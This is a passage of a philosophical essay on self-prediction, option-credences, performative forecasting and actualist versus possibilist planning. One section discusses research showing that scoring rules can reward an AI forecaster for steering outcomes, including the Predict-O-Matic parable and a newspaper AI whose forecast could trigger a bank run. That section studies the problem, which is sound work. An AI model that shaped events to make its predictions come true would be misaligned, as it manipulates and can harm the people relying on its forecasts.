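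Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle measure an option-credence. The student agrees to a price of 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if she studies, without knowing whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. As long as she has no idea which, the deal gives her no reason to study or not to study. If her credence that she will study is 0.6, buying and selling are both worth 0 to her. At a price of 50, buying would be worth 10 and selling −10, so an agent who judges a deal by the worse of the two would refuse. She would accept only a price that matched her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will get, and that if she followed other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, she would refuse at any price. Still, the example shows that an option-credence can have some connection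 with betting, even though ordinary bets can't reveal it.

### Useless is not the same as irrational

Spohn also made a simpler argument, that a person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Since the act's probability doesn't affect her choice, there is no sense in attributing such a probability to her.

The premise is true for comparing options within a single ordinary decision, as the student's calculation showed, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Hájek quotes a parallel from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In Savage's theory, acts have no influence on which state of the world is actual, so how much the agent would like one state or another makes no difference to a choice. People still have such preferences. They can want a sunny day even though they can't affect the weather.

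Rabinowicz gives three answers of his own. First, if option-credences are merely useless, a person has no reason to give them up when she starts to deliberate. Second, they may save her effort, since she needn't spend long on an unattractive option that she thinks she is very unlikely to take. Third, they help to explain why some decisions are unstable. Spohn replied in correspondence that the last two answers treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation, which it was never meant to be.

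Hájek cites a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent starts with a credence in each option, uses those credences to calculate how good each option is, raises her credence in the options that look better, and calculates again. The instability appears when the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo deliberates this way. While he expects to go to Damascus, Aleppo looks safer, so he should lean more towards Aleppo. As he does, Aleppo starts to look more dangerous. He has no reason to change his credences only when he is equally inclined towards both cities and gives himself a 0.5 chance of surviving in either.

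His case is the reverse of the student's. He needs an option-credence to compare his options by the causal theory, but not to state his overall probability of surviving. His chance of surviving is 0.1 given either city, so the interval is a single number, and he could state it even if the strong thesis were true.

A causal theorist who wants an answer for the man therefore has a reason to reject the strong thesis. Levi instead accepts it, and holds that problems of this type, including Newcomb's, are not proper decision problems because setting them up requires probabilities for the agent's own choice.

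Joyce, another causal theorist, rejects Levi's thesis but agrees with some of it. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Heart of DARCness* that he treats a half-formed intention as a partial belief about what one will do that helps to make itself true. On this model, the student has an overall probability of passing. It is 0.55 if she leans neither way, 0.75 when she is 90% of the way to deciding to study, and 0.80 once she has decided. But Joyce calls it fallacious to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". Liu and Price (2018) argue in *Deliberation and Prediction* that his disagreement with Levi is largely about how to use words such as "belief", "evidence" and "prediction".

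Her probability is rational and accurate at every stage if Joyce is right, but it rises from 0.55 to 0.80 as she gets closer to a decision, without her learning anything about the exam. She would be mistaken to wait and see where it settles before deciding.

### Hájek's case for option-credences

Hájek thinks the burden of proof lies with those who would forbid assigning probabilities to the options you are deciding between. He argues that a deliberating person is uncertain what she will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty.

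He also asks what happens to the credence when deliberation begins. A month before the exam, the student could look at her record and think it 60% likely that she would study the night before. At seven o'clock that night, she has the same record and remembers her estimate. According to the strong thesis, she must now have no credence about whether she will study. Once she decides to study, she has a credence again, this time at or near 1. But the usual Bayesian rule is that people should change their credences only in response to evidence, and sitting down to decide gives her no new evidence about her past.

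Rabinowicz suggests on the defenders' behalf that one part of the mind may keep the credence while the part that chooses has no access to it. More recently, Price has suggested that a deliberating agent may have "muted" credences about her choice, which don't guide her decision in the usual way. But as Hájek says, a muted credence is still a credence. If the student has one, her overall probability of passing exists, and the first objection to it fails.

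In another example, a woman has a full description of someone's options, tastes and habits, and on that basis thinks it 70% likely that this person will take a certain option. She then discovers that the description is of her. It would be odd if the discovery wiped out her opinion. It would be just as odd if she couldn't compare how likely she was to take different options. Hájek, choosing a drink in a restaurant, thinks he is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Comparisons like these are enough to narrow the student's interval. If the student thinks she is more likely to study than not, her chance of passing is above 0.55.

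The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for events that nobody is deliberating about. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis forbids him a credence about going to Iraq, it also forbids him one about her worrying. Similarly, the student would lose her probability of passing, and with it her probability of attending her friend's celebration or keeping a scholarship that depends on the result. Hájek acknowledges that defenders can accept these consequences, so they don't refute the thesis. But they show that it would forbid many forecasts to a person whose decisions affect many things.

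Hájek's objection about vanishing credences is the most damaging to the first charge, because the strong thesis conflicts with a rule that most Bayesians accept. His appeal to the uses of option-credences is less decisive. Game theorists do assign players probabilities for their own moves, for example in *correlated equilibrium*, where each player acts on a signal and everyone knows how likely every player is to make each move. But a probability can be part of a theorist's model even if the player has no use for it while she is choosing.

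### Marathons and lotteries

Katia Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, replies that Hájek attacks an implausible version of the thesis and tests it on choices that are too easy, such as ordering red wine, which takes no willpower. She borrows a harder case from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would require months of training, and she has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a second version, the woman never breaks such resolutions, but a lottery decides who can enter the race and she has a 30% chance of a place.

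A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but Vavova argues that the woman should see them differently, because she can't decide to win the lottery but she can decide not to give up training. If she treats her perseverance as a matter of chance, she is wrong about what she controls, and she may cause the failure she predicts. Yet if she believes she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring her record. And if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Vavova thinks anyone who gets married or tries to stop smoking faces the same puzzle.

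Vavova concludes that deliberation *complicates* prediction, but she doesn't tell people to ignore the statistics. A smoker who disregards how often people fail to quit may try at a stressful time, with nobody to help. Vavova sketches two ways deliberation might complicate prediction. Perhaps the woman should be more confident of success than her record suggests, because success is up to her. Or perhaps her record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds, so she should hold the 30% less firmly. The first suggestion conflicts with the principle that credences should match known chances, and neither yet gives her a number to use.

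Vavova identifies a real difference between the two marathons, but it gives little support to the strong thesis. Most of the woman's uncertainty is about whether she will keep training after she has resolved to. Her 30% is therefore close to P(finish | resolve today), a conditional probability of the kind Levi and Spohn do not object to. The student has the same uncertainty on a smaller scale if she might open her book at seven and close it again at eight. That possibility already affects how much she gains by starting.

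### What is right in the thesis

Liu and Price defend a narrower version of the thesis, which Hájek calls the DARC thesis, short for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". They first argue that gaps in a person's credences are normal. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. An airport arrivals board likewise shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning. Liu and Price suggest that deliberation is also a process of updating, so it naturally leaves a gap until it ends.

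The comparison doesn't fully answer Hájek. Miss Marple suspends her credence because she has found new evidence, but the student has found none. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and offer a second argument to account for it.

This argument draws on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. When someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather rather than look for signs of what you believe. You answer a question about your mind by answering one about the world, which philosophers call *transparency*. Moran holds that the same is true of action. When someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally answer by thinking about what to do. In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and also whether he expects to order it. He has to answer the first question by deciding,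 and while he is deciding, he has to answer the second the same way. If she asks about tomorrow's toast instead, he can give her a forecast.

On this view, deliberation keeps you from finding out what you will do by treating yourself as an object of study. You can still know what you will do once you have decided, or have a credence that comes from a tentative decision. Liu and Price also accept that a person might keep a record of an earlier credence while she deliberates, and they think whether to still call it a credence is largely a matter of terminology.

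Transparency explains why it was odd for the gambler to predict that he would lose his money, and for the student to give herself a 60% chance. Each made a forecast when it was time to make a decision. But the argument shows only that a forecast can't replace the decision, not that it is irrational to have a forecast for another purpose.

People sometimes need to forecast their own choice before they have finished deliberating. Hájek mentions someone choosing between job offers from two universities, who becomes more likely to accept one when its dean adds $10,000 to the salary. Suppose that job would mean moving house, and she has a month to reply but must tell her landlord by Friday whether she wants to pay extra for a lease she can break. The value of that lease depends on how likely she is to move. Estimating that she is 70% likely to move, and paying accordingly, would be more sensible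 than rushing her choice of job.

Levi could reply that on Friday she is choosing a lease, and that he allows her to predict her choice of job because it comes later. This reply would be consistent with what he says about future choices, but it would limit his thesis to the moment of choice and leave out most of the time people spend making up their minds. The student could then give herself a 60% chance at any point in the evening until she considered whether to open the book. A founder stating her company's chances would have to give a separate probability for each option in her current decision, and each probability could include her expectations about all her later decisions.

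## What if the estimate changes how hard you try?

The calculations so far assume that the student's belief about her chance of passing doesn't affect how much she studies. The third charge is about cases where it does.

Let *p* be her estimate of her chance of passing, and f(p) her actual chance given that estimate. A *fixed point* is a value of *p* at which f(p) = p, so her estimate is still accurate after she has reacted to it. Suppose her chance rises steadily with study time, from 0.3 if she doesn't study at all to 0.8 if she studies all evening. Three students facing this exam might react as follows.

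| Student | How she reacts | f(p) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraged | Studies only if *p* is at least 0.5 | 0.8 if *p* ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.3 |
| Complacent | Studies only if *p* is below 0.5 | 0.8 if *p* < 0.5, otherwise 0.3 | None |
| Relaxing | Studies for a share 1 − *p* of the evening | 0.8 − 0.5*p* | About 0.53 |

The relaxing student's fixed point is the solution of p = 0.8 − 0.5p. If she believes her chance is 0.8, she studies for only a fifth of the evening and her actual chance is 0.4. If she believes it is 0.4, she works harder and her actual chance is 0.6. If she believes it is about 0.53, she does just enough work to make the belief correct.

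None of the three acts on the comparison that should decide the matter. An evening's study is worth 60 to her and an evening off is worth 30, whatever she thinks her overall chance is. A student who acted on those figures would study whatever anyone told her, and f(p) would be 0.8 for every *p*. But reacting to a forecast isn't always a mistake. If a tutor who has seen the paper tells her that her chance is 0.4, she may reasonably conclude that the paper is hard and that studying will help less than she thought. The table doesn't cover this case because it keeps the 0.8 and the 0.3 fixed.

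### Two forecasts that would both come true

The discouraged student goes to bed if she hears her flatmate's estimate of 40%, and her actual chance of success is then 30%. If she hears her mother's estimate of 75%, she studies, and her chance is 80%. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar student in "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948), who is so sure he will fail that he worries instead of studying and then does badly in the exam. Merton's best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

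The discouraged student can't use evidence to choose between believing 0.8 and believing 0.3, because either belief would be accurate if she held it. Knowing everything about the exam and about herself wouldn't change this. Track records don't help either. If a forecaster told a hundred such students that their chance of passing was 0.8, about 80 would pass. If another told them it was 0.3, about 30 would pass, so both forecasters would be well calibrated.

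One of the two beliefs is better for her, though, and she can choose between them by choosing whether to study. Once she decides to study, that decision makes 0.8 accurate. She doesn't have to believe 0.8 first, since she can start studying while still expecting to fail.

In "Is Life Worth Living?" (1895), William James imagines a climber whose only escape from a mountain is a terrible leap. If he trusts himself to make it, his feet are steady and he gets across, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is trembling, jumps in despair, and falls. James thought the climber would be wise to believe he will make it, because he needs that belief to succeed.

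The student controls her studying directly, but the climber can influence his steadiness only through what he believes. He can't simply decide to jump calmly, so his P(success | jump) has no single value until we know how confident he is. Giving the student two conditional probabilities instead of an overall one avoids the feedback, because 0.8 and 0.3 are correct however she reacts to hearing them. This doesn't work for the climber, because hearing the conditional probability may change it.

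Hilary Greaves (2013) describes a purer case, in which a man's chance of clearing a chasm equals his credence that he will clear it. Every credence from 0 to 1 then matches his chance, so he loses no accuracy by being certain of success. The case is more troubling if confidence helps less than that. Suppose the climber's chance is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is his credence. His chance is 0.9 if he is certain of success and 0.1 if he is certain of failure, and the only accurate credence is 0.5. If he holds that credence instead of being certain of success, his chance of surviving falls from 0.9 to 0.5. James's advice would leave him slightly overconfident but much more likely to live, if he could follow it. Few people can make themselves certain at will, although he might steady himself by remembering jumps he has made before.

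### A forecast that nobody can get right

The complacent student has the opposite problem. If she believes a forecast below 0.5, her chance of success is 0.8, and if she believes a forecast of 0.5 or higher, it is 0.3. So no forecast she believes can be accurate.

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell describes a case where seeing a prediction changes what someone does. Researchers have a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. It predicts a rebellious subject, Bob, well until the researchers show him its predictions. If he sees a prediction that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the prediction is below 50%, he does. Askell compares this with the proof that the *halting problem* can't be solved, meaning that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. The proof uses a program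 that consults the supposed tester and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts.

Askell suggests that it may be impossible to predict free agents in every situation, even with full information about them, and that this may not matter much. Bob's case supports both claims. He follows a simple rule, so a forecaster can know exactly what he would do on seeing any given number. The forecaster could seal a correct prediction in an envelope, but any prediction shown to Bob would be wrong.

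Askell also uses Bob to argue against Joyce's view that how likely you are to do something is never a reason for doing it. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, then how much he will enjoy doing something depends partly on whether he expected to do it, so he can sensibly take that expectation into account.

### Continuity and the public forecast

Economists worried about this problem before Merton named it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He argued that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being predicted.

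Two papers replied in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. This means that the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, distinguished public predictions, which may affect events, from private ones, which don't. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which might win votes for the leading candidate (the *bandwagon effect*) or for the one behind (the *underdog effect*).

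For a single number, a drawing can prove this. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both running from 0 to 1, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. Any curve drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, and the forecast is accurate wherever it does. The relaxing student's line crosses the diagonal at 0.53, but the complacent student's graph jumps over it at 0.5. Continuity guarantees a fixed point, but a graph that jumps can still have one, and the discouraged student's has two.

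The proof shows only that an accurate forecast is possible, as *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses. The paper also cites Richard Henshel's objection that people's reactions are rarely continuous. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found a different limit. In its model of a market under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

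Henshel's objection is stronger for one person than for a crowd. A single student may well either study or not, with nothing in between. But if thousands of complacent students all hear the same forecast *p*, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a share 1 − *p* of them will study and the pass rate will be 0.8 − 0.5*p*. Together they behave like the relaxing student, so a forecast of 0.53 will be accurate for the group even though each member either studies or doesn't.

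### Death in Damascus

A person can also react to a forecast she makes about herself, as in the choice between Damascus and Aleppo. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, analyses an asymmetric version of this choice. Tereza is in Damascus and can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 whether she survives or dies. Death's prediction of her choice is right 99% of the time.

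Suppose she starts out 50% likely to flee. Death is equally likely to be in either city, and by the causal calculation staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so she leans towards staying. By the time she is only 30% likely to flee, her probability that Death is in Aleppo has dropped to 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.304. Staying is now worth 3.04 and fleeing is worth 0.696 × 9 − 0.304 = 5.96, so she leans back towards fleeing.

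If she switched completely to whichever option looked better at each moment, she would go back and forth for ever. In Skyrms's model she changes her mind gradually instead, at a rate proportional to the difference in expected utility between the options:

rate of change of P(flee) ∝ EU(flee) − EU(stay)

As the two values approach each other, she changes her mind more slowly, and she stops when both equal 4.5, which with these payoffs happens when she is about 45% likely to flee. (Khan gives 0.474, but the payoffs in Khan's table yield 0.449.) By the same rule, the credence of the student deciding whether to study rises all the way to 1, because studying is worth 30 more to her however likely she is to do it.

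If Tereza is 45% likely to flee, she hasn't yet made a decision. In Skyrms's model, she remains undecided. In Joyce's, she can let a chance device decide for her, and this mixture of fleeing and staying is the only choice she wouldn't want to change on learning she had made it. An evidential decision theorist would tell her to stay and save the cost of the journey, because she has a 1% chance of surviving in either city.

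### Retraining a forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can try to find a fixed point by trial and error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the forecaster is a machine-learning model whose predictions affect the data it encounters. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. When predictions go wrong, companies usually retrain the model on the newest data. The paper examines when repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

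Suppose a forecaster publishes a predicted pass rate each year for a large group of students who relax when the forecast is high, and she uses each year's actual pass rate as the next year's forecast. If she starts at 0.8, her forecasts run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, and so on. The gap between her forecast and about 0.53 halves each year.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable forecast if

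ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The *loss function* measures the model's errors. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. The relaxing students have a sensitivity of 0.5.

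Now suppose a crowd of complacent students all have thresholds between 0.45 and 0.65. As the forecast rises across that range, the pass rate drops from 0.8 to 0.3, so the sensitivity is 2.5. A forecast of 0.55 would be accurate. But if the forecaster starts at 0.5, her next forecasts are 0.675, 0.3 and 0.8, and she then keeps alternating between 0.3 and 0.8. Simon's proof guarantees that an accurate forecast exists but doesn't give her a method for finding it.

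The paper also distinguishes a *stable* forecast from an *optimal* one. A forecast is stable if, given the outcomes it brought about, no other forecast would have fitted them better. It is optimal if it has the smallest error when each forecast is judged by the outcomes it would itself bring about. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are close when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved, but they can differ.

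The stable forecast is far from the most accurate one for James's climber if his chance of success is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is his own forecast. The stable forecast is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If he is certain of success, he survives nine times in ten and the expected error is only 0.10, the same as if he is certain that he will fall. A forecast of 0.5 has the largest expected error of any from 0 to 1, yet retraining converges to it because the sensitivity, 0.8, is below 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved the general point that the only stable forecast may be the worst one available, even where retraining is sure to converge.

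Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a forecaster can predict well either by learning how things are or by steering them towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A confident forecast and a despairing one both make the climber's outcome more predictable than an honest forecast of 0.5 does, and they score equally well under squared error.

### Rewarding the forecaster

People who pay for forecasts often use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes. Squared error is one, where lower is better. These rules work on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens when it does.

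Suppose a higher forecast encourages a student to study more. When told that the chance of success is *p*, the student studies for a share *p* of the evening, which makes the actual chance f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, because f(0.6) = 0.6.

| Forecast she hears | Her chance of passing | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
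| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A forecaster who wants the best score should tell her that she is certain to pass, even though he knows her chance will then be 0.8. Overstating her chance lowers his score, but making the result easier to predict raises it by more. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that this could explain why people are systematically overconfident. That is speculation, and a simpler explanation is that confidence can help people succeed, as it does the climber, whether or not anyone scores their forecasts.

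Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people's reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at certainty. When there are only two outcomes, a rule can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as you like. But it must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, as if an expert could earn millions of dollars for a forecast near two thirds and a few cents for one near a half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

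Even an accurate forecaster may have to choose between fixed points. In one example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The forecasts that would be accurate once published are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Of these, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, although publishing 0.9 will probably ruin the bank.

Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about this danger. A company trains a machine to make accurate predictions, and its customers act on them. People at the company realise that this training might favour self-fulfilling predictions, although nobody intended the machine to influence anything. That depends on how the machine is trained. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive to steer outcomes disappears if the forecaster treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while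 adjusting the forecast, then observes the new probabilities and adjusts again. The final forecast then depends on the starting one. The newspaper's forecasts would drift down to 0.1 if they started at 0.55, and up to 0.9 if they started at 0.65. A forecaster trained this way has no incentive to cause a bank run, but could still cause one by accident.

### Random forecasts and forecasts meant to fail

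*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomising, even if outcomes don't vary continuously with her forecast. Suppose she tells a random 40% of complacent students 0.499 and the rest 0.50. The first group study and pass at a rate of 0.8, while the rest don't study and pass at a rate of 0.3, so the overall pass rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. Her forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated when rounded to the nearest percentage point.

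Perdomo gives efficient methods for finding such forecasts, however abruptly people react to them. The version he works out in detail protects the forecaster against tests that change only gradually with the forecast. An observer who separated forecasts of 0.499 from forecasts of 0.50 would still find that 80% of the people in one group passed and 30% in the other. Perdomo also proves that a forecast can pass all the calibration tests and still have the largest possible error. For example, if every climber were told they had a 0.5 chance of survival, half would survive, as forecast, but no one could tell from the forecast which ones would.

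Accuracy may be the wrong aim. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can help them. The schools want the low forecasts to turn out wrong. If they succeed, the forecasts will look less accurate than if the schools had done nothing, so anyone evaluating the system has to estimate what would have happened without the help.

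*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) examined nearly a decade of data on a system that warns schools which students are at risk of dropping out. The system ranked students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data are also consistent with no effect. Warning schools evidently doesn't guarantee a large change in outcomes.

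### What people do when they hear the odds

The third charge, including the complaint that P(doom) breeds fatalism, depends on how strongly people react to the estimate. The most direct test would be to give some students an overall probability and others the two conditional probabilities, then record how long they studied. Each experiment described here tests part of this effect.

Some people do behave like the complacent student. In *Two Studies Examining the Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2002), Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues had 87 undergraduates play a logic game and raised the confidence of 43 of them. The more confident players did worse in the next round. In a second study, with 104 undergraduates, confidence led players to make more logic errors. Hundreds of other studies have found that confident people perform better, but many of them compare different people,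 and skilled people have reason to be confident.

Others behave like James's climber. In *Learning One's Genetic Risk Changes Physiology Independent of Actual Genetic Risk* (2019), Bradley Turnwald and colleagues tested 116 people for a gene linked to exercise capacity, then told each of them at random that they had the favourable or the unfavourable version. What people heard affected how long they could run and how their bodies responded to exercise, whichever version they had. The researchers measured these effects soon after delivering the news, in a task that made the news hard to ignore, so the effects could be much weaker in ordinary life.

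A review of longer-term behaviour gives some reason to think so. Gareth Hollands and colleagues (2016) combined 18 studies in *The Impact of Communicating Genetic Risks of Disease on Risk-Reducing Health Behaviour* and found that learning one's genetic risk had no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise. People told they were at high risk neither gave up, as the discouraged student would, nor tried noticeably harder.

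Elections offer another test, because forecasters publish the odds and voting takes some effort. A small lead in the polls can mean a large probability of winning. If a candidate is projected to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, and such forecasts typically miss by about 2 points, she has roughly an 84% chance. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that people who saw a probability of winning were more certain of the result than those who saw a projected share of the vote, and that many found the probability confusing. Probability forecasts also reduced turnout in a game where voting cost money. In surveys from real elections, people who expected a decisive result were also less likely to report voting, although that correlation could have other causes.

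A voter can stay home because of lopsided odds without being fatalistic. A single vote changes the result only if the race is extremely close, so a forecast of an easy win is also evidence that voting will make less difference. The discouraged student doesn't have a similar reason to study less, because her 40% estimate isn't evidence of how much an evening's study would help.

Polls can also change whom people vote for, but the findings conflict and don't show whether anyone tries harder. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that people were more likely to support a party that was gaining in the polls, and found no sympathy for losing parties. Besco (2016) found in an American sample that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind, especially those who often discussed their vote with others. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind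 Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report that polls can increase support for both leaders and underdogs. They attribute support for leaders to a mental shortcut and support for underdogs to a concern for fairness.

The best evidence against an effect on turnout comes from real elections. Before the 2010 elections for US state governors, Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman, John Morgan and Collin Raymond showed some voters a poll suggesting a close race and others a poll suggesting a comfortable lead (*One in a Million*, 2020). The polls changed how close people thought the election would be, but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. These voters saw polls rather than probabilities of winning, so the result doesn't directly contradict Westwood, Messing and Lelkes. But it does show that changing people's beliefs about the odds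 doesn't always change what they do.

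## Should a plan predict your own later choices or decide them?

A student can react to a forecast only if she still has choices to make after hearing it, and most undertakings involve many. If she opens her book at seven, she still has to choose to keep reading at eight, when a friend rings, and at ten, when she is tired. At seven she can choose to open the book, but she can only intend to keep reading until eleven. When she plans her evening, she can either predict her later choices, as her friend would, or treat them as hers to decide.

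The question remains even with conditional probabilities. Her chance of passing is 0.8 if she studies all evening. Suppose it is 0.4 if she gives up early, and that once she has opened the book she is 70% likely to last the evening.

P(pass | opens the book) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

This sum has the same form as her friend's sum for the overall probability, and the 0.7 is a credence about her own conduct. The effect is larger in long projects. If a founder's plan has five stages and she is 90% likely to see through each one she reaches, she is only 59% likely to carry out the whole plan.

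Levi would allow both women these credences, because he forbids such credences only about the choice a person is making now. Whether the women should use them in planning is a separate question, which philosophers have discussed mainly through one example.

### Professor Procrastinate

A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepts, he will probably keep putting the review off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less suitable who will write it. Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, published the original version of this case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986.

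Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If he accepts, he is 20% likely to write.

EU(accept) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

EU(decline) = 6

Accepting is better only if he is more than 60% likely to write the review, so apparently he should decline. Yet nothing stops him from writing it, and declining a job because he won't do it sounds like an excuse.

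*Actualism* is the view that he should judge each option by what he would actually do if he took it. *Possibilism* is the view that he should take whichever option is part of the best course of action he could follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about everything he is able to do but disagree about which of those things count as options when he asks what he ought to do. Most of the literature assumes there is a definite fact about whether he would write, whereas the sum above uses a probability. *Probabilism* is a proposed solution for people who think freedom requires an open future.

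Under possibilism, Procrastinate ought to accept, even though he would then probably bring about the worst outcome, and however terrible that outcome would be. Christopher Woodard makes a similar point about a woman who is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that this has no bearing on whether she should buy one. Possibilists answer that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but ought to decline given that he won't write. Fred Feldman adds that a friend should advise him to decline even though, strictly speaking, the advice is false. So a possibilist and an actualist could give him the same advice while disagreeing about his duty.

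The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who could refrain from killing anyone, but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one today.

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists who accepted part of this complaint. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which they separate evaluating options from choosing which options to compare. If Procrastinate compares accepting with declining, he ought to decline. If he compares everything he could do over the coming weeks, he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but Jackson and Pargetter reply, in lines that appear in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought. The reason for declining is that he wouldn't write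 the review after accepting, and if he accepted and wrote it, that reason would be gone. The reply is consistent, but Procrastinate has to send the editor one answer, and it is unclear which obligation should guide him.

A view between the two, *securitism*, counts only the courses of action that Procrastinate can secure by what he intends now. Smith adopted a view of this kind in 1978, and Douglas Portmore developed it in 2011. If deciding today to write would lead Procrastinate to do it, he should accept and write, even if he would in fact accept with no intention of writing. If he will put the work off whatever he intends today, he should decline.

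Critics object that securitism still excuses people for faults that their present intentions cannot change. If nothing the murderer could intend today would stop him tomorrow, securitism too implies that he should kill one person now. Its verdicts can also change with time. Jacob Ross imagines a woman, Sally, whose kidnappers are going to corrupt her. The best she can secure today is that in five years she will kill one person instead of two, but when the day comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone, and then she ought to do so. Timmerman and Yishai Cohen favour a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought", which takes a person's shortcomings into account and may require her to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later.

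An advantage of securitism is that it shows a planner which probability to use. Procrastinate's sum uses 20%, his chance of writing if he simply accepts, but he needs his chance of writing if he accepts and forms the firmest intention he can. If blocking out a week in his diary would raise that chance to 70%, accepting and blocking out the week is worth 7, and he should do both. But if he blocked out a week for each of his last ten reviews and wrote only two, the 20% already accounts for his good intentions, and he should decline.

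### Sophisticated and resolute planners

Economists met the same problem when they studied saving. Robert Strotz (1956) asked what a person should do if she knows her preferences will change, so that she will later abandon the plan that looks best to her today. She might bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. If she can't, Strotz advised, she should choose the best plan that she will actually follow. This is now called *sophisticated choice*. A sophisticated planner first predicts what she will do at the last decision in the plan, treats that as fixed, and works back to her current decision.

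The philosopher Edward McClennen (1990) defended an alternative, *resolute choice*. A resolute planner adopts the best plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer something else by then.

Suppose when the book arrives, Procrastinate will prefer almost anything to writing about it. He could bind himself to write, perhaps by giving a colleague a large sum to keep if he misses the deadline. Binding himself would reduce the value of the outcome by 0.5.

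| Planner | What he does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts, expecting to write, and never does | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to bind himself | Declines | 6 |
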